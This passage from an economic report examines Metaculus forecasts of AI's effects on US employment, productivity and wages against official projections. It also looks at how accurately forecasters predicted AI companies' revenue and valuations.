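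Forecasters also mentioned economic crashes and a fall in the value of technology companies. If AI stagnated and investors lost faith in it, whichever caused the other, the resulting slump could destroy jobs that have nothing to do with automation. Forecasters raised the same worry on a related question about stagnant AI funding, comparing it to the dot-com bust, but they also argued that less funding would mean less displacement. The main forecast includes some chance of stagnation, so it understates the losses that forecasters expect if progress continues.

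Recessions do not explain much of the decline. On condition that real GDP grows, 41 forecasters still expected 1.2% fewer jobs in 2035.

### The comparison with official projections

When Metaculus launched the Hub, it highlighted the six-point gap between its forecast of a 3% fall in employment and the government's projection of a rise of about 3%. Metaculus treats the government's projection as a baseline for a world with little or no AI. That figure came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2025), which projected growth of 3.1% between 2024 and 2034. The bureau has since published *Employment Projections* (2026), which covers 2025–35, the same decade as the Metaculus question, and projects growth of 3.5%, from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million.

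The bureau does allow for some effects of AI. It projects 752,100 (4.0%) fewer office and administrative jobs, partly because of AI tools, and expects AI to increase demand for electricity workers and data scientists. In its earlier projection, it already expected AI to reduce demand for customer service representatives and some clerks. But the bureau makes such adjustments conservatively and assumes that technology as a whole will advance about as fast as it has in the past.

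A more serious problem for the comparison is that the bureau assumes full employment in the final year. It starts from the number of people who will want to work and subtracts a normal amount of unemployment. Under this method, AI can move jobs between occupations but cannot cause an overall shortage of them, so the projection of 3.5% growth is not evidence against mass unemployment from AI. The bureau also warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before.

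The main Metaculus forecast is now 5.7 points from the bureau's projection. The stagnation forecast falls between them, about 2.9 points from the main forecast and 2.8 from the bureau's projection, so about half the disagreement would remain even if AI stopped improving. AI that already exists could account for some of that half. Forecasters also cite falling birth rates and low immigration, and they allow for recessions, which the bureau does not try to predict.

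The bureau and Metaculus forecasters disagree more about programming jobs. The bureau expects computer and mathematical occupations to grow by 7.3%, while the forecasters expect the number of software developer jobs to fall by a tenth.

### What the forecasts imply about output and pay

Total output equals output per hour, times the number of workers, times the hours each one works. The medians for 2035 can be combined in this way, starting from a working week of 38 hours:

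1. Productivity rises by 27.5%, which multiplies output by 1.275.
2. Employment falls by 2.2%, which multiplies it by 0.978.
3. The working week shrinks from 38 hours to 36.5, which multiplies it by 0.961.
4. The product is 1.20, so the economy is about 20% larger after ten years, having grown by 1.8% a year.

Growth of 1.8% is slightly below the 2.0% in typical government and business forecasts. Forecasters expect productivity to rise by about a quarter over ten years. With the same employment and hours, it would have to rise nearly fifteenfold to produce explosive growth of 30% a year over that period.

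Multiplying medians is only a rough check, and employment may collapse if productivity soars. But even if productivity, employment and hours all reach their 75th-percentile forecasts, growth would be only 4.1% a year. The tournament's forecasters expect an ordinary economy in 2035, and few of them can be expecting the surge that other Metaculus questions place about three years after AGI.

The wage forecast is hard to reconcile with the others. It appears to be adjusted for inflation, since forecasters mention real wage growth among their reasons. If average hourly pay rose by 3% while output per hour rose by 27.5%, workers' share of income would shrink by about a fifth. To end at 55.7%, it would have to start at about 69%. Yet forecasters expect a share of 57.8% in 2030, so most of the fall would have to happen within five years.

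The forecasts could still be consistent if pay rose much faster for high earners than for the median worker, because the tournament's wage forecasts are for the median. Forecasts of family resources, measured after taxes and benefits as a multiple of the poverty threshold, weakly support this explanation. Between 2030 and 2035, the forecast ratio rises from 4.9 to 5.2 for a family richer than 80% of others, and from 1.22 to 1.23 for a family richer than 20%.

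Forecasters expect the median wage of software developers to rise by 9.7% while the number of developers falls. The forecasters' explanations include higher productivity and limits on visas for skilled foreign workers. Even without raises, the median would also rise if companies stopped hiring junior developers, who earn the least.

### Why the forecasters disagree

The Pro Forecaster Ľuboš Saloky expects employment to fall by about 11% by 2035, after counting people who give up looking for work. The community's forecast gives about a 25% chance of a fall at least that large. Saloky thinks AI is "capital intensive, high-skill biased, and labor saving", so it will enrich people who own capital at workers' expense. He also thinks AI is changing society faster than the Industrial Revolution did and will eliminate jobs faster than people can find new uses for labor.

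Patrick Molgaard, another Pro Forecaster, agrees that the economic changes will be unusually fast but thinks displacement may still lag behind. Molgaard expects new companies built around AI to need several years to push out the old ones, and many jobs include odd tasks that AI will take a while to learn. Molgaard cites photo processing, where US employment took five years to halve after 2010 even though digital cameras had made the work nearly obsolete. The example supports the case for delay, but photo processing still shrank far faster than the community expects software development to shrink. Molgaard also doubts that AI caused most of the layoffs blamed on it.

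Another contributor to the Hub expects many jobs to survive until 2030 because some essential part of them will still need a person. This resembles Benjamin Jones's argument that the hardest tasks to automate will limit growth. By 2035, the forecaster thinks, AI will have improved enough to cause mass unemployment despite this, unless a political backlash or a technical obstacle slows it down.

Software is likely to be the first test of these views. In Metaculus' *Software Developers*, Metzger says it is first "on the chopping block" and that its workers have virtually no chance of legal protection. Adonis da Silva thinks AI could plausibly be superb at programming within two years without taking over the whole job. Forecasters on the question also list reasons for optimism, including that cheaper software could lead companies to start more projects.

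### What has happened to young workers so far

The best-known evidence of job losses from AI concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had been about 15% in July 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

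The 19% figure is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of jobs that AI eliminated. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), young people's employment fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), so nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed ones. Companies mostly hired fewer beginners rather than laying people off, 冷眸 (2026) reported for the Chinese business site Huxiu. According to the same article, the researchers caution that the gap narrows once they account for education, that part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and that it is larger than in some national surveys.

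*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used survey data and found that unemployment among new graduates in June, July and August 2026, when they enter the job market, was not unusually high compared with earlier summers. It also did not rise significantly relative to the rate for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that AI adoption was not the main cause of falling employment among early-career workers in Denmark.

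These results can all be true, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take one in a less exposed occupation, which lowers employment in programming without adding to unemployment. If this is happening, the harm will be clearer in underemployment, the share of graduates in jobs that don't require a degree. Metaculus forecasters expect underemployment among new graduates to rise from 45% in 2027 to 56% in 2035.

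Forecasters also expect unemployment among new graduates to reach 7.9% in 2027, up from about 6% when the Hub launched. Fairlie and Wu found no sign of such a rise by August 2026, so the job market would have to change quickly for this forecast to come true.

### The chance of a collapse in employment

Metaculus had questions about jobs long before the tournament, including *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027?* (2022). That question's median forecast was 6.16% in the winter of 2024–25, with an interquartile range of 4.2% to 8.1%, but only 14 people had answered. *AI Employment Futures* (2026) reports a similar median of 6.19% in February 2026 and gives the Congressional Budget Office's long-run projection as 4.4%. A rise from 4.4% to 6.2% would cut employment by nearly 2% if the labor force stayed the same size. Forecasters in the tournament instead expect no change in employment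 by 2027, and a 2% fall is close to their lower quartile.

Metaculus forecasters think a much larger fall in employment is unlikely. *Will the US employment-population ratio fall below the COVID-19 low (51.3%)* (2023) is about the share of adults with a job, which is now a little under 60%. In two readings from November 2025, 45 forecasters put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 4% and 8%. The question had 51 forecasters by December 2026. On a similar question by will_aldred (2024), *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?*, 106 forecasters put the chance at 0.3% in November 2025. The economists and other forecasters surveyed in Karger (2026) also expected only small declines in the share of people working or looking for work.

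Employment forecasts that assume AGI are much lower. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the U.S.’s employment to population* (2024) had a median of 37.5% in July 2025, from 23 forecasters. By November 2025 the median was 41.2%, from 27 forecasters, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 25% to 56.3%. A drop from just under 60% to 41% would mean about 30% fewer jobs for a population of the same size.

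That is hard to reconcile with the tournament's forecasts. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system was November 2030, which implies a roughly even chance that AGI will have existed for at least five years by the end of 2035. If employment has fallen by 30% or more in half of those cases, the chance of such a fall by then is about one in four. But the tournament's forecasters give a one-in-four chance to a fall of only 11% or more.

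The comparison assumes that both questions use a similar test for AGI and that its effect on jobs doesn't depend on when it arrives. The forecasts also come from different people and were made up to a year apart. Still, the difference between 11% and 30% is large and matches the pattern in the growth forecasts. Forecasters predict an economic upheaval when asked to imagine AGI, but something close to normal when given only a year, even if other Metaculus forecasters expect AGI to exist by then.

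## How well have forecasters predicted the revenue and value of AI companies?

Forecasters badly underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025, but were better at predicting when one of the companies would be worth $1 trillion. Such questions are useful in the debate over AI's effect on economic growth because they resolve within a few years and so test forecasters' judgment early. Unlike benchmark scores, revenue also shows how much customers will pay for AI.

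| Question | Forecast | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $17.5 billion | 9 | March 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| First year OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic is worth $1 trillion | 45% on 2026 | 73 | November 2025 | 2026 |
| One of those three has $100 billion of revenue in 2027 | 54% | 141 | October 2025 | Open |
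| First public company worth $5 trillion | June 2028 | 23 | January 2025 | November 2026 or earlier |

### What annualized revenue measures

Annualized revenue, or "run rate", is usually a company's latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, it is much higher than the past year's revenue. If the AI companies' combined run rate rose smoothly from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, they took in about $15 billion over the whole year.

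AI companies don't all calculate annualized revenue the same way. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of a year's usage, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that OpenAI declined to explain its method. When customers buy AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay, while OpenAI counts only its own share. *An update on AI’s most important number*, by You and Bye (2026), points out that this inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.

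In spring 2026 Martin Peers wrote in The Information that he wanted both companies to go public soon so that investors would get proper accounts. Anthropic has since published some, and they roughly support the figures reported earlier. Its revenue from July through September 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), an annual rate of $68 billion, which is close to the $65 billion run rate reported for the end of July.

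### Revenue at the end of 2025

In March 2025, the middle half of forecasts on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) ran from $11.1 billion to $28.3 billion. Epoch AI puts the actual total at $30.4 billion, 74% above the median forecast. The forecasters gave a 12.9% chance to revenue above $40 billion, so they must have given a chance of between 13% and 25% to revenue of at least $30.4 billion. Their median was far too low, but even a well-calibrated group should see a result that high relative to its forecasts about one time in five.

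A month earlier, Metaculus had put the same question to an AI safety student group at Harvard, where nine people gave a median forecast of $18.2 billion. In a reading from the second half of 2025, the main question's median had risen to $29.9 billion, from 13 forecasters. That was close to the actual figure, but much of the growth had already happened. By August, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion and Anthropic's had reached $5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). Their combined revenue alone exceeded the March forecast for December.

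AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed a larger group of 421 people about what would happen in 2025, and they also underestimated revenue. Their median forecast was $16 billion, nearly 50% too low. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines could beat human workers at every task. Epoch AI suggests they were more bullish about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else.

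Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting figure. The survey gave the companies' latest annualized revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI that was already months old. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the stated figure. The same growth from the true figure would have given about $22 billion, but revenue actually grew to about 4.8 times its starting level. The outdated figure and the underestimate of growth therefore contributed about equally to the error. Some people may also have forecast total revenue for the year by mistake, but Epoch AI doubts that this explains much. Of the 33 people who gave reasons, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and only two to the full year.

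Forecasters were also overconfident. Some gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 57.7% of those ranges did, the lowest share among the seven questions for which the survey collected ranges. The same people were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, so they weren't simply too cautious about AI in general.

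The companies also underestimated their own revenue growth. Anthropic had projected that its revenue would grow fourfold or less in 2026, according to Epoch AI, but its run rate rose from $9 billion to $65 billion in the first seven months. The Information reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had "optimistically projected" combined revenue of $85 billion by 2027. Their combined run rate passed $85 billion by August 2026.

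### The first trillion-dollar AI company

In September 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20% chance that OpenAI, Google's DeepMind or Anthropic would first reach a $1 trillion valuation in 2026, and a 33% chance that it would be in 2027. By mid-November, the forecast on Metaculus' *Which year will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic first reach a valuation* (2025) was 45% for 2026 and still 33% for 2027. The correct answer was 2026, which would have received 17% if forecasters had divided their probability equally among the question's six possible answers. The September forecast was barely better than that, while the November one was much better.

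News about OpenAI probably caused much of the change. In late October, reporters wrote that it might go public in 2026 at a value of $1 trillion. But Anthropic reached that value first. In February 2026, Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of $380 billion, less than half of the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money soon afterward. By April, though, Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion, compared with OpenAI's $24 billion, and Peers argued that this made OpenAI look overvalued.

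The date on which Anthropic reached $1 trillion depends on what counts as a valuation. *Anthropic Becomes a $1 Trillion AI Powerhouse* (Heffernan, 2026) dates it to a funding round in late May, but gives a value of roughly $965 billion to $1 trillion. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that sales of existing shares in July implied $1.2 trillion, though almost nobody was willing to sell. Anthropic was clearly above $1 trillion by November 19, when it went public. It sold shares at $83 each, and they closed that day at $97.17, which made the company worth about $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). All of these dates are in 2026, so the question should resolve to that year.

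Forecasters also predicted too late a date for the first company worth $5 trillion. In January 2025, their median forecast on Metaculus' *When will a publicly traded company have a market cap* was June 2028. Apple was worth $5.1 trillion in November 2026, at least a year and a half earlier.

### $100 billion of revenue in 2027

On October 31, 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B* (2025) put the chance at 54%, up from 51% in September. The next day, Ma (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* that OpenAI's chief executive had hinted at $100 billion in revenue for 2027. The 47.3% in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 45.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) is the chance that the forecast itself would be above 45% a week later, not the chance of $100 billion in revenue.

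The 54% forecast now looks too low. If the question requires $100 billion over the calendar year, Anthropic needs to average $25 billion a quarter in 2027. Starting from $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach that total by growing about 11.5% a quarter. Its revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, down from 144% in the one before. OpenAI is further from $100 billion. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below its own target, according to Forlini.

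### Will revenue keep growing this fast?

OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Epoch AI writers You and Bye had expected growth to slow as the companies became larger, and call the acceleration "simply astonishing".

You and Bye consider two explanations for the surge in revenue. It may be temporary, caused by AI coding agents becoming good enough for everyday use in late 2025. Similarly, after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, then threefold in 2024. Alternatively, AI may keep gaining abilities that open new markets, such as running large projects or doing other kinds of office work, before sales in the old markets level off. Fast growth is more likely to last if it comes from AI improving than if it comes from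 more people adopting what already exists. Adoption usually slows after a few years, while You and Bye see good reasons to expect AI to keep improving for at least a few more.

If revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to show that by then, either revenue growth will have slowed or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. They don't consider six more years of tripling a reasonable forecast.

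The latest figures suggest a slowdown but don't clearly show one. OpenAI's revenue grew by 50% between the second and third quarters before it stalled, so the evidence of a slowdown there covers only two months. Some of its customers may have moved to Anthropic or Google, in which case overall demand for AI could still be rising quickly. Anthropic's growth has slowed to 47% a quarter, but at that rate its revenue would still multiply by 4.7 in a year, about as fast as the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew in 2025.

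### Why high revenue doesn't mean explosive growth is coming

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose by $75 billion in the first eight months of 2026. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so even if the whole increase were new output, it would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point to world growth. Ordinary growth of 3% adds more than $3 trillion a year, and growth of 30% would add more than $30 trillion.

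Some of the revenue isn't new output. If a company spends $1 million on AI instead of paying contractors to do the same work, the economy grows only if the contractors go on to produce something else. Revenue can also understate what AI contributes, because prices are falling. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, even as customers used its models more.

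Investors are also paying for part of the boom. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. That loss reflects research spending as well as the cost of serving customers, so OpenAI isn't necessarily selling its services at a loss, but it couldn't keep spending at this rate on revenue alone.

Valuations are even weaker evidence, because they reflect what investors expect one company to earn. If investors will pay 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic could justify a value of $1.75 trillion by earning $70 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output. Apple is worth almost three times as much, and people don't generally take that as a sign of explosive growth. Share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with AI's long-term effects. On its first day of trading, Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion just before noon and about $260 billion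 less by the close.

AI companies' revenue could still contribute to explosive growth by paying for more computing power, as in Epoch AI's growth model. But explosive growth would require AI to raise output across most of the economy, and a few companies' sales are too small to show whether that is happening.

### What this record says about 2035 and 2100

One boom in AI spending determined the outcome of nearly all the revenue and valuation questions, so they are not independent tests. They are some evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, and stronger evidence that forecasters should use wider ranges. Errors in yearly growth also compound. In the AI Digest survey, actual revenue growth was 1.4 times what forecasters expected, and an error of that size repeated for ten years would make a forecast wrong by a factor of 29.

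In normal times, world output is easier to forecast than AI companies' revenue, because it has grown steadily for more than a century, while forecasters had only a few years of the companies' revenue to extrapolate from. But the record of world output includes no period when AI could do most human work, so it is least useful for forecasting the years after AGI.

Metaculus reviewed its record on AI questions in 2023. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and answering 71% about events that happen 71% of the time scores about 0.206, so forecasters were better than chance, but not by much. They did better on 88 questions about numbers and dates, with an error of 0.096 on a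 similar scale, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. An earlier analysis, *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, found forecasters overconfident on one group of questions, with surprises in both directions. All these questions resolved within a few years of opening, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100.

AI systems may soon make better forecasts than the Metaculus community. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own experiments, reported that its Pro Forecasters had beaten the bots in every comparison. It estimated by linear extrapolation that simple bots would overtake them around June 2027. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that by November specialized AI forecasters already equaled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and expects general-purpose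 models to catch up by the end of the year.

Metaculus's questions about growth after AGI are harder to forecast, because they require predictions about both AI progress and a hypothetical world. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, though some experts doubt that AI poses a special problem for forecasters. In the summer of 2026, these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one within months.

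About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to think the systems have improved but are still behind the best human forecasters. The institute is preparing a new test and is also using the strategy game Freeciv to study forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again to check whether an AI system correctly predicted the effect.
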